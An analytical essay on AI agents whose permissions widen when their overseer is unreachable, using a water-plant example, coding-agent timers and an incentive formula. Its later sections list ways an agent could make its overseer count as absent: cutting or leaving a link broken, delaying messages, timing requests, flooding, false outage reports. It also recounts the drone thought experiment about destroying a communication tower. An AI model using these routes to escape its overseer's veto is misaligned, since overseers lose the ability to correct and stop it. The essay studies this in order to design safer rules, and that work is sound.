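# Incentives for an AI agent to make its overseer unreachable when its permissions widen in the overseer's absence

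## Rules that tie an AI agent's permissions to contact with its overseer

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to take actions, such as editing code, sending messages, moving money or opening valves. Organisations that run agents usually require human approval for some actions, so they must decide what the agent may do when no human answers. Some give it more freedom in that case. For example, a town might let the agent at its water plant change the chemical dose without approval once the night engineer has been unreachable for fifteen minutes. Such a rule has practical appeal, but it may give the agent a reason to become hard to reach. The agent could cut the communication link, delay a report, or announce an outage that never happened.

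An agent's overseer is the person or team entitled to approve, correct or stop it. Its permissions are the actions it is currently allowed to take. Contact means a working two-way link, over which the agent can report and receive the overseer's instructions, so a plant that can send alarms but cannot receive commands is out of contact. The overseer is absent when they count as unreachable under a rule, whatever the cause. An engineer awake at her desk with a dead modem is absent, and so is one who sleeps through a ringing phone. The trigger is the test for absence, most often a time limit on replies.

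*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and argues that they can set it separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. The essay ranks agents by the human's role, which ranges from running the work, through approving it, to only observing. A rule that changes an agent's permissions when its overseer is absent moves the agent along that scale without changing its software. OpenAI's glossary for its coding agent Codex uses the term "approval policy" for the rules on when the agent must ask before it acts. What the agent does if it asks and nobody replies is a separate choice.

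### Three kinds of rule

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent runs a water treatment plant that draws from a river. It can read the sensors, run the pumps and wash the filters on its own, but it needs the on-call engineer's approval to change any chemical dose. At two in the morning a storm muddies the river, and in the same hour the plant's outside communications fail. The agent calculates that the dose of coagulant, which clumps fine dirt together so the filters can catch it, should go up by a fifth. It requests approval and gets no answer.

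A widening rule gives the agent more permissions when its overseer is out of contact. Here, the agent may raise the dose itself after fifteen minutes of silence from the engineer. A freezing rule lets the agent keep its existing permissions but gives it no new ones. The pumps and filters keep running, the dose stays at the last setting the engineer approved, and the request waits. A narrowing rule gives the agent fewer permissions when its overseer is out of contact. The agent might lose control of the pumps too, and be allowed only to shut the plant down in an orderly way.

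Let C be the set of actions the agent may take while in contact with its overseer, and A the set it may take in the overseer's absence. Under a pure widening rule, A contains all of C and something more; under a freezing rule, A equals C; and under a narrowing rule, A is a proper subset of C. Real rules can mix these, for instance by letting the agent change the dose in the overseer's absence but forbidding it to restart a stopped pump, so such rules are best classified action by action. Even under a freezing rule, a lost link puts the agent at a disadvantage, because it can no longer ask for approval to give a higher dose, which it would sometimes get.

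Some plants run unattended at night under conventional control software. TPO's *Advanced Instruments, an Expert Staff* (2023), a trade magazine article, describes one in Massachusetts that is fully automated overnight. Its chemical feed follows the reading of a single flowmeter. If that meter fails, someone on the staff has to make the small decision to flip a switch so that the feed follows four separate filter meters instead.

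The waterworks standards of the Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board (2012), a body of state and provincial health and environmental managers, lean towards narrowing permissions. An unattended plant must shut itself down on every major alarm and may not restart itself. A certified member of staff must be on standby at all times, with remote control of the plant and within reasonable travelling time. The standards are less definite about a lost communications link. They require designers to consider the response to one and the plant's manual to cover emergency operation during a communications failure, but they do not prescribe what that operation should be. Under the standards, the control system should also make its own adjustments on minor alarms. On its face, this wording leaves room for a rule that widens the system's permissions over dosing when the link is lost, provided that no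 major alarm has sounded and the reviewing authority agrees.

Companies that sell coding agents have gone further, though these agents' mistakes usually do less harm than a waterworks' would. Google's agent Jules draws up a plan and shows it to the user before it writes any code. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, if the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan, so there is "no need to babysit". This is a widening rule, because the agent must wait while the user is present and undecided but may begin once the user has been gone long enough.

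For a while in mid-2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered its own questions when the user did not. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how the agent asked one user which approach he wanted, then chose for him and started work while he was still thinking. This happened three times before he discovered that a 60-second timer was responsible. Anthropic has since turned the timer off by default, but users can opt in. Tsukuboshi's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (2026) explains that, for those who do, the agent goes ahead with whichever option the dialog had pre-selected. It is arguable whether this was fully a rule that widens permissions in the user's absence, since the timer governed questions about approach and Claude Code has a separate setting for permissions. But Thariq, who wrote on the forum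 Hacker News as the engineer behind the change, acknowledged that some users had come to rely on the question as a safety gate, though he had not built it as one.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, comes close to a freezing rule. When its agent asks to switch modes and the user doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the request lapses and the agent receives the answer "rejected". In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user had asked for plan mode, in which the agent plans without changing the code. He missed the prompt while working on another task, and the agent stayed in its ordinary, less restricted mode. In *Switch Timer is useless*, another user missed a prompt to leave plan mode, which kept the agent from starting work he had already told it to do. Freezing therefore preserves whatever permissions the agent holds when the silence begins, and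 these may be too many or too few. The agent did nothing to cause the silence in either account.

### Why a sensible designer might choose the widening rule

Waiting for the overseer can cause harm. If the river turns muddy and the coagulant stays at yesterday's dose, dirt will get through the filters, and it can carry microbes and shield them from the disinfectant. Shutting the plant down avoids that, but the town then has water only until its tanks run out. Official advice on industrial AI faces the same problem. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with domestic and foreign partner agencies, addresses the owners of critical infrastructure. According to Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*, it recommends human-in-the-loop protocols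 that stop AI models from taking potentially dangerous actions without human intervention, and failsafe mechanisms that let AI systems fail "without disrupting critical operations". A plant can follow both recommendations while the link to its overseer is up. When the link is down, changing the dose goes against the first and shutting down goes against the second.

The strength of this argument depends on how the plant is built. The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board requires plants to store enough treated water to meet demand whenever an automation fault interrupts production. A plant with a day's supply in its tanks can follow a cautious rule that a plant with an hour's supply cannot. A designer who can buy a bigger tank or a spare radio has less need to give the agent more freedom.

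Links also fail for innocent reasons, and people fall silent for innocent reasons even more often, so silence is poor evidence of an objection. If the engineer approves nineteen out of twenty requests when she can see them, a rule that treats her silence as a refusal gets her answer wrong nineteen times out of twenty. The twentieth request may be the one that makes people ill, though, so the count alone does not show whether the rule is a good one. With coding agents, silence mostly wastes time. Thariq said he added the timer because users complained that unanswered questions were blocking long jobs, and one of them replied that he had come back to what he hoped was an hours-long run and found it stuck on an early question. This will happen more often as agents work longer between human inputs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that among the longest Claude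 Code sessions, the time the agent works before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

Some agents work where communication is always poor. Seawater blocks most radio signals, as does rock in a mine, and a signal to Mars takes between three and twenty-two minutes each way. An enemy may also jam a military link. In these places the overseer is normally out of reach, so a rule that forbids every unapproved action in her absence may prevent the agent from doing its job. Designers don't have to widen permissions when contact is lost, though. Overseers can instead grant broad permissions in advance that hold with or without a link, and the US directive on autonomous weapons does not treat a lost link as permission to choose new targets. But where the overseer's judgment would be much better than the agent's, a natural rule is to require her approval when she can be reached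 and let the agent decide when she can't.

The arguments for widening an agent's permissions when its overseer is unreachable assume that the agent doesn't affect how often that happens. Storms cut lines and engineers sleep through calls at a certain rate, and the designer weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of the agent's mistakes. That comparison is the right one if the agent can't influence the communication link or the trigger that widens its permissions, and it may well favor widening them. If the agent can influence either one, the rule itself helps determine how often the overseer is unreachable, and the comparison has to account for that.

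### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known example of an AI system attacking the link to its overseer comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) quotes the society's report of the talk at length. Hamilton described a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human overseer giving the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, and each no-go kept it from earning points, so in the story it killed the overseer. The trainers then taught it that killing the overseer would lose it points, and it instead destroyed the communication tower that the overseer used to call it off.

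None of this happened, even in simulation. On 2 June the society added a note to its report in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had conducted such a simulation. By then the story was circulating on social media as fact, and *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated it false. Hamilton still maintained that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but this is a judgement about incentives, supported only by argument.

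The War Zone touched on a gap in the argument when it asked how the drone could have fired if the system required human input before a strike. If the drone had needed approval to fire, destroying the tower would have gained it nothing, because no approval could have reached it afterwards. The story makes sense only if the drone could fire unless told to stop. Its overseer then held a veto, and the drone cut the link to escape that veto, which it had reason to do even if no rule rewarded it for the overseer's silence.

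A widening rule gives the agent a second reason to cut the link to its overseer. The first is that the engineer at the water plant can order the agent to stop something it is already doing, and a dead line removes that check, just as the fallen tower did. The second is that the agent needs the engineer's permission to change the dose. Under a freezing rule, it would still lack that permission if the line went dead, but under the widening rule it gets permission after the line has been dead for fifteen minutes. An approval requirement alone gives an agent no reason to cut the link and some reason to keep it open. The widening rule lets the agent meet that requirement by being out of touch. Whether interference would benefit the agent depends on how likely the engineer is to say yes, how long she takes, and what the agent stands to lose.

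### Instrumental incentives and corrigibility

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps to reach another goal. The agent in this example can have such an incentive to cut off its overseer without disliking the overseer or valuing independence. If its only goal is clear water, and a dead telephone line is the quickest way to a higher dose that would clear the water, it has a reason to disable the line. It can also have a reason to keep the line working, since the engineer may know that the mud comes from a burst main and will be gone in ten minutes. Whether the incentive exists depends on the goal, the rule and the surroundings, and it can exist without ever affecting what the agent does. The agent will act on it only if it works out the connection by planning, or if training has rewarded actions that happen to exploit it.

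Corrigibility is the property of an agent that accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. An agent that carried out every order it received, but also made sure that few orders got through, would be obedient in a narrow sense without being corrigible. A corrigible agent can still act when the link to its overseer is down. If a storm breaks the link and the rule permits a change of dose, an agent that makes the change, logs it, tries to restore the link and accepts being overruled in the morning has not resisted correction. An incorrigible agent may take the same action at 2.15, but it differs from the corrigible one in what it did about the link beforehand.

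## When losing contact pays: the calculation

A simple model can compare what an agent gains by cutting off its overseer with what it risks. The numbers are arbitrary and don't describe any real agent, but they help show which features of a rule create the incentive and which only change its size.

### The gain from interfering

Suppose the agent at the water plant works in one-hour periods. The overseer is absent in any given hour with probability p0 if the agent leaves the link alone, and with a higher probability p1 if it interferes. An hour's work is worth V_C to the agent when the overseer is in contact and V_A when the overseer is absent, measured in progress towards the agent's goal, with zero meaning no progress. Interfering reduces that progress by a one-time amount c. With probability q, someone discovers the interference and the agent loses L. The effects of interfering last for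 T hours.

An agent that leaves the link alone can expect p0 × V_A + (1 − p0) × V_C from each hour. Interference puts p1 in place of p0, which adds (p1 − p0)(V_A − V_C). Over T hours, after the cost and the expected penalty, this comes to:

Net gain = T(p1 − p0)(V_A − V_C) − c − qL

Suppose the chance that the overseer is out of contact is 0.05 if the agent leaves the link alone (p0) and 0.95 if it interferes (p1). Suppose also that an hour is worth 6 to the agent in contact and 10 out of contact, as it might be under a rule that widens its permissions in the overseer's absence. An hour is then worth an average of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.2 without interference and 9.8 with it, a gain of 3.6. If the agent loses 1 by interfering and has a one-in-five chance of losing another 5, its expected loss is 2 and its net gain is 1.6. If the effects last ten hours, the expected loss is still 2 but the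 gain is 36, for a net gain of 34.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a related result about agents that can influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button. Agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when this requires a sacrifice, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. In the water plant's case, the surroundings limit how much patience matters. If a standby engineer can drive over in half an hour, a dead line gives the agent only half an hour out of contact, however far ahead it plans.

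### What the engineer's answers are worth

The value of contact to the agent depends on how often the engineer approves its requests and how quickly she replies. Suppose an hour is worth 2 to the agent if the coagulant dose stays the same and 10 if the dose goes up. An hour in contact is then worth 6 on average if the engineer replies at once and approves half the requests. It is also worth 6 if she approves every request but takes half an hour to reply. Slow approval can therefore give the agent as much reason to cut off contact as frequent refusal does.

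Now suppose she replies at once and approves nineteen requests out of twenty. An hour in contact is worth 9.6, and an hour of absence is worth 0.4 more. Interference gains the agent 0.36 an hour, so its effects must last at least six hours to outweigh the 2 the agent loses by interfering. The agent has little to gain from losing contact with a quick and agreeable overseer, but an overseer who agrees to everything isn't much of a safeguard.

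The fifteen-minute wait in the widening rule also reduces the agent's gain from losing contact. Because the dose stays unchanged until the wait ends, the first hour of absence is worth 8 to the agent instead of 10. This turns the one-hour gain of 1.6 into a loss of 0.2. But the agent waits only once, so if the line stays dead for ten hours, its gain falls only from 34 to 32.2.

### Penalties and detection

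A designer might keep the widening rule and punish interference instead. To cancel the gain, the penalty L has to reach (T(p1 − p0)(V_A − V_C) − c) / q. In the example, that is 13 when the effects last one hour and 175 when they last ten. If the penalty stays at 5, the chance of discovery would have to rise from 20% to 52% to deter the agent in the one-hour case. In the ten-hour case, the agent would still gain 30 even if discovery were certain.

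A penalty of 175 may also be impossible to impose. Clark's preprint *The Veto Variable* (2026), on why an agent might work against human override, uses a formula much like the one above. It multiplies the chance that a manoeuvre succeeds by what the agent recovers, then subtracts what the attempt itself uses up and the expected harm from any intervention it provokes. Clark points out that, for most goals, no intervention can take more from the agent than everything it hoped to achieve. Ten hours at the water plant are worth at most 100 to the agent, so it can't lose 175. The same problem arises for a single hour, which is worth at most 10 when the penalty needed is 13.

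Even if the overseer could take away everything (10 for one hour or 100 for ten), the chance of discovery would still have to be at least 26% for one hour and 35% for ten. Better logs would therefore help more than harsher punishment in this example. Making the interference less likely to work would also help. Clark calls that the real lever when writing about attempts to remove the overseer's power altogether. A spare radio that the agent can't reach brings p1 down towards p0. When the two are equal, the agent gains nothing from interfering, even under a generous widening rule.

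Clark also warns that such a calculation covers only a single round. An agent with more time could first weaken the deterrents, for instance by persuading the plant's managers that the link logs waste storage, and interfere later when q is lower. The formula treats q as fixed, so it doesn't account for this preparation.

### When a freezing rule rewards interference

On most nights under a freezing rule, losing contact only deprives the agent of a possible approval. Suppose an hour on such a night is worth 7 to the agent when the overseer is reachable and 6 when the overseer is not. Interfering with contact then leaves the agent 0.9 an hour worse off, before counting any other disadvantages.

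The calculation changes if the overseer is about to revoke a permission. Suppose the engineer has decided that the agent washes the filters too often and plans to take the pumps away from it. The revocation has to reach the agent over the link. If it arrives, an hour is worth only 3 to the agent, but if the link is down, the agent keeps the pumps and an hour is still worth 6. With the other numbers unchanged, the net gain over one hour is 0.9 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 0.7.

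| Case | V_C | V_A | Hours | Net gain | Penalty that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening rule | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Widening rule | 6 | 10 | 10 | 34 | 175 |
| Freezing rule, revocation pending | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| Freezing rule, revocation pending | 3 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 130 |

The agent can gain from interfering even if it isn't certain that the revocation is coming. If it puts the probability of revocation at s, an hour in contact is worth 7 − 4s, which drops below 6 once s exceeds 25%. After the cost and the penalty are included, the agent gains from interfering for one hour if s is more than about 81%, and for ten hours if s is more than about 31%. An agent that reads the staff's messages might well be confident enough to meet either threshold, whereas one that learns of a revocation only when it takes effect has no reason to interfere on that particular night.

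### The condition that removes the incentive

The agent's losses from interfering, including penalties, can outweigh its gain from absence, but only if they are large enough every time. A more robust approach is to remove the gain by ensuring that absence is never worth more to the agent than contact, counting everything that could arrive over the link: approvals, refusals, revocations and an order to stop. If V_A is no greater than V_C, making absence more likely can't raise the agent's expected value, and any losses from interfering reduce it. This holds for any horizon and any chance of discovery.

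If V_A exceeds V_C by even a small amount, the agent gains from interfering over a long enough period, provided that the cost, the penalty and the chance of discovery stay fixed. The break-even period is (c + qL) / ((p1 − p0)(V_A − V_C)), which is about thirty-three minutes in the first example.

The condition has to hold in every situation the agent can foresee, because the agent chooses when to interfere. Under the freezing rule, an hour in contact might be worth 7 on each of nine ordinary nights and 3 on a tenth night, when a revocation is pending. The average is 6.6, more than the 6 that absence is worth. A designer who checked only the average would conclude that the agent prefers contact, but the agent would still gain 0.7 by cutting the line on the tenth night.

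Stop orders make the condition hard to meet. If the engineer orders a complete stop, contact is worth 0 to an agent that cares only about clear water. Losing contact may then leave the agent better off, even under a narrowing rule. Suppose the rule lets the agent keep watching the tanks and shut the plant down in an orderly way, and the agent values this at 2 an hour. By interfering, the agent then loses 0.2 over one hour but gains 16 over ten. To satisfy the condition by the rule alone, the designer would have to make absence worth 0 too, so the agent would stop whenever the link failed and the benefits of unattended operation would be lost. The alternative is to change what the agent values, so that receiving a stop order is no worse for it than carrying on.

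Preventing an agent from leaving a link broken takes a stricter condition than preventing it from cutting one. Cutting takes effort, but leaving a storm-damaged line alone saves effort, so c becomes negative. On an ordinary night under the freezing rule, restoring contact for an hour is worth 0.9 to the agent. If the effort of repair counts as 1 on the same scale, the agent will leave the line dead, even though it prefers contact to absence and would never have cut the line itself. It will make the repair if the outage would otherwise last two hours. This matters because, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out, the 2015 definition of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues includes a tendency to repair safety measures when they break. An agent has its own reason to do so only if contact is worth more to it than absence by at least the effort of the repair.

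### The same structure as a causal diagram

Researchers on agent incentives often draw such a problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to the things they directly affect and never form a loop. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use nodes for the agent's decision, for the utility it tries to maximise, and for everything else that matters to the problem. At the water plant, an arrow runs from the agent's action to contact, because the agent can cut the line. Another runs from contact to permissions, because the widening rule depends on whether the overseer is reachable, and another from permissions to the goal, because clear water depends on the dose that the agent may set. The main path is therefore:

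action → contact → permissions → goal

The weather also has an arrow into contact. A separate path runs from the action through discovery and the penalty to the goal.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from Carey and Everitt's group, uses a more everyday example. A lecturer who wants good test results must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the decision can't change it. The weather has the same role in the water plant's diagram.

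Everitt and colleagues call this kind of incentive an instrumental control incentive. To test for one, they ask whether it would matter to the agent's goal if the agent could choose its effect on a variable X separately from the other effects of its decision. Formally, let U be the agent's utility, and let U(X_d) be its utility if X took the value that decision d would give it while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. An instrumental control incentive on X exists in a given situation if, under every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ.

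The first example passes this test. The agent's best policy over one hour is to interfere, which has an expected value of 7.8 after the cost and the penalty. If the cost and the penalty still applied but contact were the same as if the agent had left the line alone, the expected value would fall to 6.2 − 2 = 4.2. The difference of 3.6 is the part of the effect that comes from the change in contact, and it is also the first term of the formula for net gain.

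If the penalty is 20 instead of 5, interference lowers the agent's expected return by 1.4, so its best policy is to leave the line alone, for an expected 6.2. But if contact were as it would be after interference, without the cost or penalty, the agent would get 9.8. It therefore still has an instrumental control incentive, which the penalty outweighs. If the logs failed one night and the agent knew it, that alone would make interference worthwhile.

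Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. "Admits" means that the incentive appears for at least some choice of numbers. Such a path requires both that the agent can influence X and that X matters to its goal. The formula multiplies the corresponding quantities, p1 − p0 and V_A − V_C, so the result is zero if either is zero.

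Drawing the diagram needs no numbers, so it is useful early in a design, but it doesn't show whether the agent gains from keeping contact or from losing it. A freezing rule also has a path through contact, because approvals and revocations travel over the link. The diagram is the same on an ordinary night, when the agent wants the link up, as on the night of the revocation, when it wants the link down. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. The theorem also covers only a single decision, so it treats the agent's later choice of dose as fixed.

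*Human Control* (2023) defines a shutdown problem in which the AI makes two decisions. The first affects what instruction the human gives. The second is whether to obey that instruction, which affects whether the system shuts down and, in turn, utility. An obedient but incorrigible agent could use the first decision to keep instructions from being sent or heard.

An agent can cause an outage without having an incentive to cause one. For example, an agent that uploads a night's sensor readings over a narrow link may crowd out the engineer's call. If contact made no difference to the agent's goal, the lost call would be a side effect, which the definition by Everitt and colleagues excludes. The engineer would be just as unreachable, but the remedy would be a wider link or a smaller upload, and changing the permissions rule would not help.

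### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula values both contact and absence by a single goal that stays the same all night. It also assumes the agent is sure of its own judgement, since the higher dose is worth 10 whether or not the engineer would have approved it. Clark limits the argument to "settled" agents, meaning those that see no corrective value in human intervention. Suppose instead that the engineer refuses half the requests because on those nights the higher dose would do harm, making the hour worth 0. If the agent can't tell the nights apart, raising the dose without asking is worth 5 to it on average, while asking her is still worth 6. Absence is then the worse option, even under the widening rule. An agent that is unsure of its goal may have a similar reason to stay in contact.

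Current agents may not pursue goals as steadily as the model requires. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on a language model in small grid worlds. The agent reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. But the key still influenced its behaviour when there was no door, and made it less successful than in matching grids without a key. Grid worlds are very different from a water plant, but these results suggest that such an agent can take a simple intermediate step towards a goal and can also be drawn to things that don't serve that goal, so the formula would predict its behaviour only roughly.

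The agent needs foresight because interference lowers its reward now and raises it later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method, proves that an agent optimised one step at a time has no control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all of them. If cutting the line and changing the dose are separate steps, the one-step agent considers only the reward it loses by cutting the line. However, the result concerns what the training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues caution that the trained agent might still pursue a multi-step plan for other reasons. Training can also teach an agent that foresees nothing to interfere, if interference happens to coincide with higher reward.

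Finally, the agent has to value what the extra permissions let it do, after weighing everything else it cares about. Thorstad raises this point against arguments that AI systems will avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so the conclusion needs further assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much each one matters to it. Thornley's theorem makes one such assumption, that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button and cares only about the results. The formula for net gain assumes the same about the link. If the agent did mind, its dislike of tampering would add to c, and a strong enough dislike would make interference a net loss over any horizon the plant allows.

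Experiments can test whether usefulness sways real agents. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, includes a pair of tasks in which the agent is allowed to take a certain shortcut. The shortcut helps with only one of the tasks, so a difference in how often agents take it would show the effect of usefulness with permission held fixed. A similar pair for lost contact would keep the widening rule in both tasks and make the extra permissions useful in only one.

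The same caution applies to the penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, observes that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, however anyone describes it. A plant may threaten in its manual to withdraw an agent that tampers with its link, but if the threat doesn't influence the agent's choices, L is zero.

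## How an agent could make its overseer count as absent

The formula for net gain represents interference as a single act that raises the chance of absence from p0 to p1. But an agent could produce absence in several ways, and which of them work depends on the trigger. Every trigger responds to a sign of the overseer's absence rather than the absence itself, so the agent only has to affect that sign, which could be a missing reply, a status signal from a modem or a statement by the agent.

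An absence is self-caused if the agent produced it, prolonged it, or failed to repair it when it could have. The agent at the water plant could break contact so that the engineer can't reach it. It could leave the link working but make the log show a request with no reply. Or it could leave both alone and report an outage that isn't happening.

### Six routes to absence

The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story ended contact by destroying a tower. An agent that looks after a plant's communications equipment could end contact by taking the link down for maintenance at a moment that suits it. This would be a deliberate act, and the overseer really would be out of contact. Equipment logs that the agent can't edit would show whether its command came just before the outage. The command alone wouldn't prove that the agent meant to cut off its overseer, because links do need maintenance. A pattern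 of outages mainly at times when the overseer's absence is useful to the agent would be stronger evidence.

That comparison needs care at the water plant, because the same storm muddies the river and brings down the line. Even if the agent caused no outages, they would cluster in the hours when it seeks a higher dose. A fair comparison would look only at equally stormy hours, and compare those when the agent needed approval with those when it already had it. Suppose the line normally fails in 5% of stormy hours. If it failed in 15 of 100 such hours when the agent needed approval, and the failures were independent, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A single plant might take years to collect that much evidence.

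Leaving a failed link unrepaired also affects whether the overseer can actually be reached, but because it is an omission, the logs contain no suspicious command. An investigator could check whether the agent had received the fault notice, whether it had the means to make the repair, and how quickly it fixed the same fault when it had no request pending. Even a slow repair doesn't prove that the agent wanted the overseer to be absent, since it may have left the link down just to avoid the effort of repairing it.

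The agent can also delay or omit a message. Suppose the river starts to turn muddy at ten in the evening, when the engineer is awake, but the agent doesn't ask for a higher dose until two in the morning. The link has worked all night, but the record shows a request that nobody answered. This is usually an omission, although the agent can get the same effect by actively switching off an alert (the section on training covers incidents in which agents stopped alerts). The evidence is the time between the sensor reading and the message, measured by clocks the agent doesn't control. If the agent was only waiting for a second reading or working through a queue, it should be just as slow with messages that it would benefit from sending quickly.

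The agent can delay requests that have no natural deadline until hours when the engineer is less likely to answer. If she misses 2% of requests at three in the afternoon and 60% at three in the morning, moving a request to the night raises the chance of absence by 58 percentage points. The delay changes the record, but every entry is true. Nothing breaks, so c is only the loss from waiting, and the chance of discovery q is small. The agent may also have an innocent reason to work at night, such as cheaper electricity. An investigator would have to compare many requests to see whether those the engineer was likely to refuse came at night more often than those she was likely to approve.

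An agent can also make its overseer look absent in the record by sending so many requests that the important one goes unanswered among forty others. If the messages overload the link, the overseer really does become unreachable. A faulty sensor or an overcautious agent could produce just as many messages, so the signs of deliberate flooding are that the extra requests were unnecessary and that they multiply when the agent expects a refusal. Cursor users have reported an unintentional version of this problem. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user complained that the agent sometimes asked up to ten questions at once and went on without the answers when the time ran out. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a report by another user, adds that each new set of questions removed the previous one from the chat history.

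An agent could falsely report an outage without changing anything else. This is the easiest route to expose, because a log kept at the engineer's end will show whether the link was working. But a false report may be an honest mistake. If a request lapsed and Cursor's agent reported that the user had refused it, the agent would only be repeating what the software had told it. So an investigator needs to know what information the agent had when it made the report.

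### How the trigger decides which routes work

The table shows which routes can make the overseer count as absent under three common triggers. Whether the agent gains by using a route depends on what the extra permissions are worth to it.

| Route | What it changes | Act or omission | "No reply in N minutes" | "Link down" | "The agent judges the overseer unreachable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End contact | Fact | Act | Works | Works | Works |
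| Leave the link unrepaired | Fact | Omission | Works | Works | Works |
| Delay or omit a message | Record | Usually omission | Works | Fails | Works |
| Time requests for quiet hours | Record | Act | Works | Works only for outages the agent can foresee | Works |
| Flood the overseer | Record, or fact if the link clogs | Act | Works | Works only if the link clogs | Works |
| Report a false outage | Report | Act | Fails | Works only if the status signal passes through the agent | Works |

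A time limit on replies is useful to the designer because it covers both a dead line and a sleeping engineer, but it also gives the agent most of its ways to make the engineer count as absent. If the clock starts when the agent logs a request as sent, fifteen minutes can pass without a reply because the message never left the plant. If the clock starts only when the engineer's phone confirms delivery, neither an unsent message nor one sent over a dead line starts it, so the agent gains nothing by cutting the link. But the agent also gets no extra permissions when a storm cuts the link, and storms were the reason for the rule.

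The agent's incentive to interfere also depends on the length of the wait. With a limit of thirty seconds, an engineer who is making coffee counts as absent. Suppose this raises p0 to 0.9. If an hour is still worth 6 to the agent in contact and 10 in absence, interference that raises the chance of absence to 0.95 adds only 0.2 an hour, compared with 3.6 in the original example. A very short limit therefore gives the agent little reason to interfere, but only because the overseer rarely counts as present.

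If the agent's permissions widen only when the link to its overseer is broken, the agent gains nothing by delaying messages. A false report of a broken link won't work either if a separate device monitors the link. The agent can still cut the link or leave it broken. But under this trigger, a sleeping engineer with a working phone never counts as absent, so the plant may have to wait all night for her.

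If the agent judges whether the overseer is unreachable, all six routes work, and the easiest is to declare her unreachable. The agent can do this without lying. It might ring the office at two in the morning, get no answer, and conclude in good faith that nobody is available, without trying the engineer's mobile. A rule that leaves the judgement to the agent must specify how hard the agent has to try to reach the overseer, or require independent confirmation that she is unreachable.

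### Coding agents that proceed after silence

Vendors of coding agents have mostly chosen time limits, and much shorter ones than fifteen minutes. According to Cognition's documentation page *Interactive Planning* in July 2026, the coding agent Devin went ahead with a plan by default if the user gave no feedback within thirty seconds. Users could change the setting or click "Wait for my approval". Cognition has since replaced the page with a general one that doesn't mention the rule.

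Cognition's announcement of Devin 2.1 describes a different arrangement, in which Devin waits for approval when it is unsure about its plan and otherwise proceeds unless the user has told it to wait. This trigger doesn't depend on whether the user is present, but as with a trigger based on the agent's judgement of absence, whether a human has to approve depends on the agent's own assessment. An overconfident agent would skip approval on plans that needed it, without interfering with any link to the user.

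Google's agent Jules approves its own plan some time after the user navigates away, and Google's guide to reviewing plans doesn't give the time limit. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that reviews every plan that doesn't require human intervention, and reports that this cut task failure rates by 9.5%. The review may improve the plans, but Jules still gets to start work because the user has left.

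Users who turn Claude Code's question timer back on can set it to 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Some other dialogs, including those that Claude Code forwards to a remote device, have a deadline with a safer result, because the software cancels the dialog and takes its "no-action default". Permission prompts follow separate rules. When developers build their own applications on the same software, Anthropic says, a permission request pauses the agent until the application returns a response.

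An agent might also be able to change the timer that governs its own requests if the timer is stored in project files, which coding agents routinely edit. Before version 2.1.290, Claude Code let a project's settings files set the timer for unanswered dialogs, but it now ignores that setting there.

OpenAI's Codex may give its agent even more direct influence over the time limit. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide that the tool vendor Aident published under a pen name, explains that a question from Codex can carry an optional time limit, after which the software may resolve it without the user. Some users found that written instructions stopped the model from adding the limit, while others still saw it. If that account is right, the model helps decide for each question whether the user's silence will count as an answer. An agent can also influence the answer itself. Gamecraft's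 coding agent has an optional timer that selects the AI's first suggested answer after 60 seconds, unless the user sets a different limit.

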